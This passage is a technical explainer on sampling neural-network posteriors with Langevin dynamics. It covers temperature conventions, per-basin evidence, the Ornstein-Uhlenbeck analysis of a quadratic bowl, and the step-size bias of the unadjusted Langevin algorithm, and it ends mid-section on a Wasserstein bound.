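# Langevin dynamics and posterior sampling of neural networks: why samples favour minima with large evidence

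## Cost, posterior and evidence

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training usually means searching for one setting of the parameters that fits a collection of examples. Bayesian statistics instead uses a probability distribution over all possible settings, the posterior, which weighs each setting by how well it explains the examples and how plausible it was beforehand. The posterior for a network of realistic size cannot be written in closed form, but a computer can draw samples from it. One way to do this is Langevin dynamics, a method from statistical physics that adds random noise to gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which moves the parameters downhill on a cost function in many small steps.

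With noise of the right strength, the parameters never settle, and in the long run they visit each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. The cost of a neural network has many separate minima. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argued that samples tend to come from the minima whose surroundings hold the most posterior probability, and that this is why one random sample often does better on new data than the parameters with the lowest cost.

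A network generalises if it performs well on new inputs from the same source as the training examples. Test error measures this as the rate of mistakes or the average loss on a held-out set. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, insist that this set share no examples with the training set. A minibatch is a small random subset of the training examples, used to estimate the gradient at each step with less computation than the full set would need.

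### From Bayes' rule to the training cost

Take a classifier with parameters w, p of them in all, which assigns a probability P(y | x, w) to each possible label y of an input x. The training data D consist of N labelled examples. If the labels are independent of one another once the inputs and w are fixed, the probability of all of them together is a product, one factor per example. Bayes' rule combines this product, the likelihood, with a prior distribution P(w) that expresses what one believed about the parameters before seeing any data:

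P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log P(w | D) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) − log P(w) + log P(D)

The sum over examples is the cross-entropy loss that practitioners already minimise when they train classifiers. The usual prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ for every parameter, and its negative logarithm is (λ/2)‖w‖² plus a constant. The term log P(D) does not involve w at all. Collecting everything that depends on w gives the cost

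C(w) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

and the posterior is proportional to exp(−C(w)). The second term is the familiar weight decay: its gradient, λw, pulls every weight towards zero at each step.

Other training recipes correspond to other assumptions in the same way. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) lists the common ones. Gaussian noise on a numerical target gives squared error in place of cross-entropy, a Laplace prior gives a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and a flat prior gives no penalty. So anyone who trains with weight decay is using a prior, even if they don't think of it as one. For example, adding a decay of 0.0005 to the mean loss over 50,000 examples gives λ = 0.0005 × 50,000 = 25, which amounts to a belief that a typical weight is about 0.2 in size.

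### Why the cost is a sum, and what temperature means

Training software normally reports the mean loss per example, L(w), rather than the sum. Dividing the whole cost by N doesn't move the minima, but it does change the distribution being sampled, because the cost sits in an exponent. If two parameter settings have equal norm and their mean losses differ by 0.001, then with 50,000 training examples their summed losses differ by 50, and the better setting is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times more probable. Using the mean loss in the exponent by mistake would make the ratio only 1.001, so the data would barely affect the samples.

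The temperature T divides the cost, so the distribution is proportional to exp(−C(w)/T). In Langevin dynamics, the strength of the noise sets T. At T = 1 the distribution is the Bayesian posterior, and as T falls towards zero it concentrates around the weights with the lowest cost. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) uses this definition and calls the distribution a cold posterior when T is below one.

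Many authors put a multiplier β, the inverse temperature, on the mean loss instead. Since the summed loss is N times the mean loss, the conversion is β = N/T, and the Bayesian posterior sits at β = N. For the 50,000 examples above:

| Distribution | β | T | Odds from a mean-loss gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold posterior | 500,000 | 0.1 | e⁵⁰⁰ |
| Bayesian posterior | 50,000 | 1 | e⁵⁰ |
| β equal to √N | 224 | 224 | 1.25 |
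| Mean loss in the exponent, no multiplier | 1 | 50,000 | 1.001 |

Dividing the whole cost by T rescales the log-prior as well as the loss, whereas some authors divide only the loss by T. With a Gaussian prior, tempering the whole posterior with prior variance 1/λ gives exactly the same distribution as tempering only the likelihood with prior variance T/λ. The two conventions agree at T = 1.

In regression, temperature is hard to tell apart from an assumption about noise. According to *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026), if the targets carry Gaussian noise of variance σ², tempering the likelihood at T yields the exact posterior of a model with noise variance Tσ². Tempering can't be reinterpreted this way in classification because, as Edeling and Coveney (2026) point out in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*,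 softmax cross-entropy has no noise variance to adjust. T = 1 therefore has a definite meaning for a classifier, but for a regression model it has one only once σ² is fixed.

The same value of T can mean different noise levels in different papers. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) runs Langevin dynamics on the mean squared error over P examples and defines the noise strength T relative to that mean. The stationary distribution is a valid posterior for a model whose label noise has variance TP/2. With 1,000 examples, setting T to 1 would mean assuming a noise variance of 500 on labels of order one, and the sampler would learn almost nothing. This is not an error in the paper, which treats the noise as a quantity to vary, but a reader who carried T = 1 over from one paper to another would be off by a factor of hundreds.

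Edeling and Coveney argue on practical grounds for using the mean loss instead of the summed cost. They fitted a Gaussian around one trained network, kept only the few directions in parameter space along which the loss curves most, and counted how many directions they needed for 90% intervals to cover 90% of held-out points. On a toy curve with 50 data points, the mean-loss version needed 2 directions and the Bayesian (summed-cost) version needed 31. With 1,000 points the Bayesian version needed 43, and its predictions got visibly worse. On a dataset of concrete strengths, the mean-loss version met the target with 3 directions, while the Bayesian version reached only about 60% coverage with 50.

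These results seem to reflect the approximation more than the posterior. More data should narrow a posterior, and it does so fastest in the directions that the method keeps. The remaining uncertainty lies in directions that the method discards. A sampler that moves through the full parameter space avoids this problem but has others.

A separate reason to care about β of order N comes from Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*. They study Langevin dynamics with infinitesimal steps, started from the prior, and bound the gap between test and training error, averaged over the noise, at any moment of the run. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the gap is at most

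√( (β L₀ + log(1/δ)) / 2N )

where L₀ is the expected mean loss at the start. Neither the number of parameters nor the running time appears. The bound is informative only if β is no larger than about N, and at T = 1 exactly it just misses for two-class problems. A network that begins by guessing has L₀ of about log 2 = 0.69, which gives a gap of 0.59, worse than a coin flip. One needs T above roughly 1.4 before the number says anything. The authors are also clear that a small gap is not a small test error, because noise can close the gap by raising the training error.

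### Three ways to use a posterior

One can make predictions with the minimiser, a posterior sample or the posterior average. The minimiser is the setting of the weights with the lowest cost and therefore the highest posterior density. Ordinary training with weight decay tries to find it. A posterior sample is one setting drawn at random from the posterior. To compute the posterior average, one runs many samples on the same input and averages the probabilities they assign to each label. Arbel and colleagues regard only the average as properly Bayesian, since it alone takes the whole distribution into account. It also needs the most computation, because every prediction requires running many networks.

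For squared error, Helias and colleagues show that the expected error of a randomly drawn network equals the error of the average prediction plus the variance of the individual predictions around that average. A similar result holds for log loss. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) calls the error of the average prediction the Bayes generalisation error and the error of single samples the Gibbs generalisation error. The Bayes error can never exceed the Gibbs error because the negative logarithm is convex. Averaging is not guaranteed to lower the classification error rate, though in practice it usually does.

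The minimiser has no fixed place in this order. In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, and the minimiser makes the same point predictions as the posterior average. A single sample then always has a higher expected squared error than the minimiser, by the variance of the samples' predictions. If the minimiser's prediction misses the true value by 0.1 and the samples' predictions scatter around the minimiser's with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected squared error doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. So Smith and Le's observation does not hold for all posteriors. A single sample can have a lower expected error than the minimiser only if the cost is not a single quadratic bowl.

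In actual networks, the ranking varies. Cheng and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all standard image datasets. They compared several approximate posteriors, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, with a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, which stands in for the minimiser. Methods that fit an independent Gaussian to each weight came last even at their best temperatures. Methods that train a group of networks while pushing them apart often matched or beat the single network and were much less sensitive to temperature. One Gaussian approximation did well on log loss but badly on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. None of these methods is a long Langevin run, so the experiment cannot settle how true posterior samples would rank. It does show how easily the performance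 of an approximation can be mistaken for that of the posterior itself.

### Evidence, one basin at a time

The denominator of Bayes' rule, which dropped out of the cost because it does not depend on w, is the evidence:

P(D) = ∫ P(D | w) P(w) dw = (λ/2π)^(p/2) ∫ exp(−C(w)) dw

The first form is the average probability that the model gives to the training labels when its parameters are drawn at random from the prior. The evidence is large if a good share of these parameter settings explain the data fairly well, and small if only a few finely tuned ones do. Statisticians have long used the ratio of two models' evidences to choose between them.

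The evidence is an integral over the parameters, so it does not depend on the parameterisation, but the minimiser does. For example, if we replace a positive parameter with its logarithm and transform the prior to match, the peak of the posterior density generally moves to a different model, although the posterior probabilities are unchanged.

When a cost has several minima, each has a basin, the region of parameter space from which gradient descent, in the limit of tiny steps, flows to that minimum. The basins tile the whole space, apart from boundaries with no volume, so the total evidence is the sum of the integrals over the basins. Smith and Le call each integral the evidence in favour of that minimum. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, doesn't change its output, so a layer of 800 units with distinct weights has 800! equivalent arrangements, and the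 matching basins have equal evidence.

Smith and Le claim that if Langevin dynamics runs at T = 1 for long enough, with small enough steps, the probability of finding the parameters in a given basin is proportional to the basin's evidence. The evidence depends on how much of the prior the basin takes up as well as on its depth. Suppose the parameter settings in one basin give the training labels a joint probability of 0.9 but take up only 10⁻⁸ of the prior, while those in another give a probability of 0.3 and take up 10⁻⁶. If the prior density is about equal in the two basins, the lowest-cost parameters are in the first. But the first basin's evidence is 9 × 10⁻⁹ and the second's is 3 × 10⁻⁷, so the sampler is in the second about 33 times as often.

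Smith and Le concluded from this that posterior samples are "biased in favor of local minima whose evidence is large", and that this explains why a single sample often has lower test error than the minimiser. Their appendix gives the argument but no measurements. The proportionality is hard to dispute if the sampler draws from the posterior, but that is a strong assumption for a large network, because the sampler must cross between basins many times. Whether larger evidence leads to lower test error is an empirical question. The argument also leaves out that a sample lies somewhere on the slopes of its basin rather than at the bottom, and in the linear model this scatter was purely harmful. A single sample beats the minimiser only when the better choice of basin lowers test error by more than the scatter raises it.

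## One quadratic bowl: how gradient plus noise draws from the posterior

If a basin is quadratic, one equation of motion lets us calculate exactly how widely posterior samples scatter inside it, how long a sampler takes to produce them, and how much the scatter raises the loss.

### The Langevin equation

The French physicist Paul Langevin described a small particle in a fluid by two influences, a steady force and the random jostling of molecules. With the parameters of a model in place of the particle, and the slope of the cost in place of the force, the equation is

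dw = −∇C(w) dt + √(2T) dB

The term −∇C(w) dt is gradient descent in infinitely small steps. The increment of Brownian motion, dB, gives each parameter a fresh Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance dt. Multiplying it by √(2T) makes the noise variance 2T per unit of time. The equation is called "overdamped" because it has no momentum. The gradient sets the parameters' velocity, not their acceleration, so without noise they would stop wherever the gradient is zero.

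Over a short time h, the gradient moves a parameter by h times the slope, while the noise moves it by about √(2Th). With a slope of 10, T = 1 and h = 0.0001, the gradient contributes 0.001 and the noise 0.014, so the path looks almost purely random over such short times. The gradient's contribution grows faster because its steps add up while the random ones mostly cancel, and it equals the noise's at about h = 0.02.

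### The long-run distribution

The distribution of many independent paths settles, although each path keeps moving. For simplicity, take a single parameter w, and let ρ(w, t) be the density of paths at w at time t. The current J is the net probability that crosses w from left to right per unit time.

The gradient contributes −C′(w)ρ, velocity times density. For the noise, imagine that in each interval h every path jumps a distance δ = √(2Th), to the left or right with equal chance. Half of the paths within δ to the left of w cross it to the right, and half of those within δ to the right cross it to the left. If the density is the same on both sides, the crossings cancel. If it has slope ρ′, the difference is −½δ²ρ′, which is −Thρ′, or −Tρ′ per unit of time. Gaussian kicks of the same variance give the same answer. So

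J = −C′(w)ρ − Tρ′

Since paths neither appear nor vanish, the density at a point changes only by the difference between what flows in and what flows out:

∂ρ/∂t = −∂J/∂w = ∂/∂w (C′ρ) + T ∂²ρ/∂w²

This is the Fokker-Planck equation. Helias and colleagues derive it from the mean and variance of a short step, and note that it is exact for Gaussian noise.

The density stops changing when J has the same value everywhere. A constant current other than zero would have to bring probability in from infinitely far away on one side and carry it off on the other, which can't happen if the cost climbs in both directions. So J = 0, and the equation becomes ρ′/ρ = −C′/T. The left side is the derivative of log ρ, and integrating gives

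ρ(w) ∝ exp(−C(w)/T)

At T = 1 this distribution is the posterior. Physicists call the zero-current condition detailed balance. It means that equal numbers of paths cross in each direction between any two neighbouring points.

With many parameters, the same density still makes the current zero at every point, so it is still a stationary solution. One can show that ρ converges to it from any starting point by tracking the relative entropy between ρ and the target, which measures their mismatch and is zero only when they are equal. Up to a constant, T times the relative entropy is the average cost minus T times the entropy of ρ, which grows as ρ spreads out. *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures* (Wibisono, 2018) describes Langevin dynamics as steepest descent on this quantity, with the target as its only stationary point even when the target has several peaks. The gradient lowers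 the average cost, the noise raises the entropy, and the two balance at the posterior. Convergence can take extremely long when high barriers separate the minima.

The argument works only if exp(−C/T) has a finite integral. Weight decay guarantees this for a classifier, because cross-entropy is never negative, so the density falls at least as fast as a Gaussian. Without weight decay, a linear classifier that separates its training data perfectly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights, and the sampler drifts outwards forever.

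### Why the noise has variance 2T

Noise of variance D per unit of time gives a long-run density proportional to exp(−2C/D). The factor of 2 appears because the noise contributes to the probability current with coefficient D/2, so sampling from exp(−C/T) requires D = 2T.

The factor of 2 in the noise variance is easy to forget. Noise of variance 1 per unit of time gives samples at T = 1/2, where the density is proportional to the square of the posterior, as if every training example had occurred twice and the prior had been twice as precise. Noise of variance 4 gives samples at T = 2, where the density is proportional to the square root of the posterior. Without noise, the parameters move to a minimum and stay there. With very strong noise, the data hardly matter and each parameter has a variance of about T/λ.

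In regression, choosing a temperature amounts to assuming a level of label noise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and the loss is half the sum of squared errors, Langevin dynamics samples the posterior at T = σ², not at T = 1. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) sets the temperature this way, by matching the long-run distribution of its Langevin dynamics to the posterior. For label noise with standard deviation 0.1, T = 0.01.

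### Solving the bowl

Now let the cost be C = aw²/2, with one parameter and curvature a. The equation becomes dw = −aw dt + √(2T) dB, which physicists know as the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. The mean m and the variance V of the paths obey

dm/dt = −am and dV/dt = −2aV + 2T

The gradient shrinks the variance at a rate proportional to its size, while the noise adds to it at a constant rate. For a path that starts at w(0), the solution is

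m(t) = w(0) e^(−at) and V(t) = (T/a)(1 − e^(−2at))

The distribution at every moment is a Gaussian with this mean and variance. In the long run the mean is 0 and the variance is T/a, which matches exp(−aw²/2T). The influence of the starting point shrinks by a factor of e in each relaxation time, 1/a. Once the distribution has settled, two points on the same path a time τ apart have correlation e^(−aτ), so a long run of length t estimates the mean about as well as at/2 independent samples.

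The table compares a steep bowl with a shallow one, at T = 1 and starting from w = 5.

| | a = 100 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run variance | 0.01 | 1 |
| Long-run standard deviation | 0.1 | 1 |
| Relaxation time | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mean at t = 0.05 | 0.03 | 4.76 |
| Standard deviation at t = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Independent samples in a run of length 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Average cost above the minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

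At t = 0.05, the parameter's position in the steep bowl is almost independent of where it started, while the shallow bowl's gradient has barely moved it. At equilibrium, the average loss is the same in both bowls, because the parameter typically strays ten times as far from the minimum in the shallow bowl, but the loss there is a hundred times smaller at the same distance.

A quadratic bowl with p parameters separates into p one-dimensional problems, one along each eigenvector of the Hessian A, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. Along each eigenvector, the parameters follow the one-dimensional equation with the eigenvalue as curvature, and the long-run covariance of all the parameters is TA⁻¹. If the training loss is convex, weight decay makes every curvature at least λ, so no direction has a relaxation time longer than 1/λ. With the λ of 25 from the earlier example, that is 0.04.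 A direction with curvature 50,000 relaxes in 0.00002, two thousand times faster. The sampler has to run long enough for the slow direction to relax, with steps short enough for the fast one, and these finite steps introduce an error.

Momentum narrows this mismatch. Smith and Le give the version in which the slope sets the acceleration:

d²w/dt² = −μ dw/dt − ∇C(w) + noise of variance 2μT per unit of time

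Here μ is a damping coefficient. Because the noise variance is proportional to the damping, changing μ changes how the parameters travel but not their long-run distribution, exp(−C/T). The velocity's long-run distribution is a Gaussian of variance T that is independent of w, so we can ignore it. With μ = 2, motion along both the a = 1 and a = 100 directions decorrelates in a time of about 1, and the fastest motion is an oscillation with a period of about 0.6. The overdamped equation also needs a time of 1 for the shallow direction, but its steep direction changes over a time of 0.01, so it takes many more steps to cover the same time.

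### The rise in cost: half a unit per parameter

Along a direction with curvature a, samples have variance T/a, so their average loss above the minimum is half of a times T/a, which is T/2 whatever the curvature. Over p directions, the average total is Tp/2. For the Bayesian posterior, where T = 1, the average is p/2, and individual samples vary around it with a standard deviation of √(p/2).

In their smallest experiment, Smith and Le trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, with 785 parameters to tell 0s from 1s on 800 handwritten digits. In the quadratic approximation, the cost of a posterior sample exceeds the minimum by 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. That is a large increase, since guessing at random has a total loss of 800 log 2 = 555. The approximation may be rough here, but for any convex cost the average increase is at most p, the number of parameters. Integration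 by parts shows that the posterior average of (w − w₀)·∇C(w), where w₀ is the minimiser, equals p, and convexity makes this product at least as large as the increase in cost.

Samples practically never come from near the bottom of the bowl, even though the density is highest there, because that region has very little volume. Suppose distance from the minimum is measured in units of the posterior standard deviation along each direction. With 785 parameters, a typical sample then lies about 28 units away, and the chance of a sample within half that distance is below 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

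Only some of this rise shows up as worse fit to the training data. Along each eigenvector the curvature of the cost is s + λ, where s comes from the training loss and λ from the prior. Since the variance of the samples is 1/(s + λ) at T = 1, the training loss rises by half of s/(s + λ) and the weight-decay term by half of λ/(s + λ). The sum of the loss fractions is

γ = Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ)

which is the effective number of parameters, or the number of good parameter measurements, as MacKay called it in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992). Each direction contributes a number between 0 and 1 that compares the strength of the data with that of the prior. With λ = 25, a direction with s = 10,000 counts as 0.998 of a parameter, one with s = 25 as a half, and one with s = 0.01 as 0.0004. The training loss of a posterior sample is on average γ/2 above that of the minimiser, and the remaining (p − γ)/2 is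 extra weight decay in directions about which the data have little to say. A network can thus have far more parameters than training examples and still pay only a moderate price in training loss.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) estimates the average rise around trained networks from Langevin samples with minibatch gradients. In a quadratic bowl with a weak prior, this rise would be half the number of parameters, so a much smaller estimate is a sign that the bowl is not quadratic.

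### One sample has twice the error

The higher training loss is not in itself a defect. MacKay pointed out that every well-determined parameter fits about one unit of the noise in the training data, which makes the minimiser's training loss misleadingly low. In a linear model with Gaussian noise of known variance σ², misfit can be measured by χ², the sum of squared errors divided by σ². On N training examples, the average χ² is N for the true parameters and N − γ for the minimiser. A posterior sample's χ² is on average γ higher than the minimiser's, so on average it fits the training data exactly as well as the true parameters do.

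Suppose the true parameters are drawn from the model's prior, and the labels from its noise distribution. Then the posterior is by definition the distribution of the true parameters given the data, and a posterior sample is a second draw from it. In *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*, Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026) study a perceptron, a single artificial neuron, that learns from labels generated by a "teacher" of the same kind. Because the teacher and a posterior sample have the same distribution given the data, the paper exchanges them in any average.

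The expected error of a sample follows in a few lines, and *Extending Model-x Framework to Missing Data* (2022) gives the proof for a single quantity. Given the data, let the true parameter θ have mean m and variance v. The posterior mean m then has an expected squared error of v. A posterior sample w has the same mean and variance as θ and is independent of it, so

E[(w − θ)²] = v + v = 2v

One sample has exactly twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean, because sampling adds an error equal to the uncertainty about the truth. *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (2022) gives the factor for an average of k independent samples as (k + 1)/k, so the excess over the posterior mean's error is 10% with ten samples and 1% with a hundred.

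The minimiser of a linear model is also its posterior mean, so the effect on predictions is easy to follow. The table shows average χ² on the training labels and on fresh labels for the same N inputs.

| Parameters | Training labels | Fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | N | N |
| The minimiser | N − γ | N + γ |
| One posterior sample | N | N + 2γ |

With 1,000 examples and γ = 50, the minimiser has a χ² of 950 on the training labels and 1,050 on fresh ones, while a sample has 1,000 and 1,100. The sample's training error is a better guide to the noise level, but the sample predicts worse.

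If the prior is wrong, the factor is no longer two, but in a quadratic bowl the error of a sample still exceeds that of the minimiser, on average, by the variance of the samples.

A posterior sample's squared error can be twice the best possible error even without a linear model or a Gaussian posterior. Wee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions*, apply this factor of two to pairing n points with a noisy, shuffled copy of themselves. They prove that above a certain noise level a posterior sample gets almost none of the pairs right, so its squared error is about 2n. The best possible error is therefore about n, the same as that of an estimate that ignores the data. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) states the same relation for the predictions of neural networks with a correct prior, after subtracting the label noise.

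In a network, however, the predictor with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior average of the outputs, as Nguyen and Barbier (2026) note in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*. The minimiser can be much worse. This gives a precise condition for Smith and Le's observation, at least for squared error and a correct prior. One sample beats the minimiser if the minimiser's error, excluding label noise, is more than twice that of the posterior average. In a quadratic bowl the two errors are equal, so the condition fails.

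Even when the cost is convex, a posterior sample can be a better estimate than the minimiser. If the cost is lopsided, the minimiser lies to one side of the posterior mean, and a sample has lower expected squared error in the parameters when the squared distance between the minimiser and the mean exceeds the total posterior variance. With one parameter, the two are tied when the cost rises in a straight line on one side of the minimum and has a vertical wall on the other. Such cases become less likely as data accumulate, because the posterior around a well-determined minimum approaches a Gaussian.

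Smith and Le's explanation depends on the loss having several minima, not on lopsided bowls. Large training batches reduce test accuracy in deep networks, but Smith and Le found no such drop in linear models. They attributed this to convexity, since a loss with a single minimum has no sharp minima to avoid, and had to use a network with a hidden layer to study the effect. Likewise, noise inside a single near-quadratic bowl only adds error, so any advantage a posterior sample has over the minimiser must come from which minimum it lands in.

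## The same bowl in finite steps: how the error depends on step size

A computer can't follow the Langevin equation continuously. The simplest substitute moves in steps of length h and computes the gradient once, at the start of each step:

w ← w − h∇C(w) + √(2Th) ξ

Here ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, drawn afresh at each step. This is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm (ULA), called "unadjusted" because it accepts every step without checking it against the target distribution. Apart from the noise, it is ordinary gradient descent. In training software that uses the mean loss over N examples, the learning rate is Nh. With 50,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.1, h is 0.000002, and at T = 1 each weight gets a random kick of about 0.002 per step.

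### The long-run variance

In the one-parameter bowl C = aw²/2, the update is w ← (1 − ah)w + √(2Th) ξ. Each step multiplies the variance by (1 − ah)² and then adds 2Th. In the long run the variance V is the same before and after a step, so V = (1 − ah)²V + 2Th, and

V = (T/a) / (1 − ah/2)

The correct variance is T/a, so the samples are always too widely spread. If the variance were exactly T/a, each step's noise would add 2Th to it, but the gradient would remove only 2Th − Tah². The variance therefore grows until the gradient removes as much as the noise adds.

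Wibisono points out that finite steps alone do not explain the bias, because plain gradient descent also takes finite steps and still reaches the exact minimum. In his analysis, the bias arises because the noise step spreads the distribution exactly as continuous noise would over a time h, while the gradient step is only an approximation. This mismatch prevents the two errors from cancelling.

The chain converges only if 1 − ah lies between −1 and 1, so h must be below 2/a. The table shows the steep bowl of the previous section, with a = 100 and T = 1, where the correct variance is 0.01. The last column gives the number of steps it takes for the influence of the starting point to shrink by a factor of about e in a shallow direction with a = 1.

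| Step h | 1 − ah | Long-run variance, a = 100 | Compared with 0.01 | Steps to relax, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0105 | 5% too wide | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | twice too wide | 100 |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 20 times too wide | 53 |
| 0.02 | −1 | none | diverges | 50 |

At h = 0.01, the gradient step lands exactly on the minimum from any starting point, so each sample consists only of that step's noise. The samples are independent but have the wrong variance. At h = 0.019, the gradient step overshoots and puts the parameter on the other side of the minimum, at nine tenths of its original distance. At h = 0.02, it puts the parameter at the same distance on the other side, so the noise accumulates and the variance grows by 0.04 with each step. Above h = 0.02, the oscillations grow exponentially. Gradient descent without noise has the same stability limit.

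At h = 0.001, the variance in the shallow direction is only 0.05% too large, but the chain takes 1,000 steps to relax in that direction, compared with about ten in the steep direction.

### Bias and stopping early

Suppose the chain starts from w = 5 in both directions with h = 0.001. After 1,000 steps, the average position in the shallow direction is still 1.84, and the variance is 0.87 when it should be 1. After 10,000 steps, both errors are nearly gone. In the steep direction, the variance reaches 0.0105 within a few dozen steps, when it should be 0.01, and stays there however many more steps the chain takes.

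*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) bounds the distance between the chain's current distribution and the target by the sum of two distances. The first, from the current distribution to the chain's own long-run distribution, shrinks with more steps. The second, from the long-run distribution to the target, depends only on the step size h. The bound follows from the triangle inequality, so it holds for any true distance but not in general for the relative entropy (KL divergence).

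Chok (2026), in *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers*, adds a third error, from estimating an average with a finite number of correlated samples. Smaller steps make it worse because successive samples are more alike. *Langevin Quasi-Monte Carlo* (2023) gives the mean squared error of an average over n steps as order h² + 1/(nh). The first term is the squared bias and the second is the sampling noise. The best fixed step shrinks as n^(−1/3), and the mean squared error then falls as n^(−2/3). Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes a thousand times as many steps, compared with a hundred times as many for a sampler without bias.

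The simplest test for bias is to repeat the run at a smaller step size, as Chok recommends. In the steep bowl, halving h from 0.001 to 0.0005 reduces the excess variance from 5.3% to 2.6%. If halving the step changes an estimate, the estimate was biased. Even if the estimate doesn't change, the chain may have relaxed too little at both step sizes, so this test can't replace a longer run.

### Sharp directions and sharp minima

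In a direction with curvature a, ULA samples as if the temperature were T/(1 − ah/2). The effective temperature is therefore highest in the sharpest directions, which are usually the ones that the data determine best. In the earlier example with a weight-decay strength λ of 25, a step size of 0.0001 gives about twice the correct variance in a direction where the training loss has curvature 10,000. In a direction that the data leave undetermined, where the curvature is 25, the variance is only about 0.1% too large. The extra variance therefore mostly raises the training loss and adds little to the weight-decay term.

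The chain cannot settle at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/h in any direction, however large the minimum's evidence. In terms of the learning rate, the limit on the curvature of the mean loss is 2 divided by the learning rate, so a learning rate of 0.1 gives a limit of 20. If the basin is not exactly quadratic, the chain may keep bouncing between gentler slopes higher up in it, or it may leave for another basin.

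Coarse steps count against sharp minima even below this limit. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions*, derived the part of the bias that is proportional to h for the average of any smooth function, without assuming that the cost is convex. One can apply their formula to the function that equals 1 inside a basin and 0 outside, smoothed at the boundary, where the posterior has little mass. At T = 1 the probability of the basin then changes by a fraction

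−(h/4) × (average trace of the Hessian in the basin − average trace over the whole posterior)

The trace is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. Suppose two minima differ only in that one has curvature higher by 100 in each of ten directions, which makes its trace 1,000 larger. At h = 0.001, the sharper minimum's odds against the flatter one fall by roughly a quarter, in addition to the lower weight the posterior already gives it for being narrower. With a thousand such directions the correction would no longer be small and the formula would not apply, but the effect would clearly still favour the flatter minimum. If a finite-step sampler favours flat minima, that is therefore weak evidence that the posterior favours them to the same degree.

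### A million directions

Now take a bowl with p directions, all with ah = 0.1. Each coordinate has 5% too much variance. Vempala and Wibisono (2019), in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, give the exact KL divergence between ULA's long-run distribution and the target. Per direction it is

½ [ 1/(1 − ah/2) − 1 + log(1 − ah/2) ]

For small steps, the divergence in each direction is about (ah)²/16. At ah = 0.1 it is 0.00067 without this approximation. The divergences add across directions, so the total for a million parameters with ah = 0.1 is about 670.

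A divergence of 670 means that the two distributions hardly overlap. At T = 1, the loss of a true posterior sample is on average 500,000 above the minimum, with a standard deviation of about 700. The loss of a ULA sample is on average 526,000 above the minimum, some 37 standard deviations too high, so the loss of a single sample is enough to tell the two distributions apart. But detecting the error in any single weight takes hundreds of independent samples of that weight.

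Which of the two matters depends on what the sampler is for. In a linear model, a prediction is a weighted sum of the parameters. Its mean is exact at any stable step size, and its variance is too large by at most the factor for the sharpest direction, however many parameters there are. In the previous section's example with 1,000 examples and 50 effective parameters, a posterior sample had an average χ² of 1,100 on fresh labels. With ah at or below 0.1 in every direction, ULA raises this by less than 3. Discretisation therefore barely affects test error in this bowl, although it shifts the total training loss by many standard deviations.

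### Bounds beyond the bowl

For costs that are not quadratic, there is no formula for the long-run distribution, and the available results are upper bounds. Vempala and Wibisono make two assumptions. One is that the curvature stays between −L and L everywhere. The other is a log-Sobolev inequality with constant α, which guarantees that under continuous Langevin dynamics the KL divergence shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2αt). If the step is at most α/(4L²), then after k steps of ULA at T = 1

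KL ≤ e^(−αhk) × (initial KL) + 8hpL²/α

The first term is the error from stopping early, and the second bounds the bias. The theorem allows costs with several minima because it assumes a log-Sobolev inequality rather than convexity. Any cost with curvature of at least α everywhere satisfies this inequality, and adding a bounded bump preserves it with a smaller constant. But the guaranteed constant can fall exponentially with the height of the bump. A bump of height 50 can reduce it by a factor of e⁵⁰, and the number of steps the theorem requires grows accordingly.

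The bound is loose even in the bowl. With a = 100 in all directions and h = 0.001, it is 0.8 per direction, about 1,200 times the true divergence. For a million parameters, a total divergence of 1 corresponds to h = 0.00004 under the exact formula, but about 0.000000001 under the bound. Part of the gap arises because the true divergence falls with the square of the step size, while the bound falls only in proportion to it.

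Pedrotti and Whalley (2026), in *Wasserstein mixing time of the unadjusted Langevin algorithm*, obtain a tighter result in August 2026 under a stronger assumption, that all curvatures lie between α and β everywhere, with α above zero. They measure the bias by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one has to move the samples, in root-mean-square terms, to turn one distribution into the other. If h is at most 1/β, the distance is at most

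6h √(κβp), with κ = β/α

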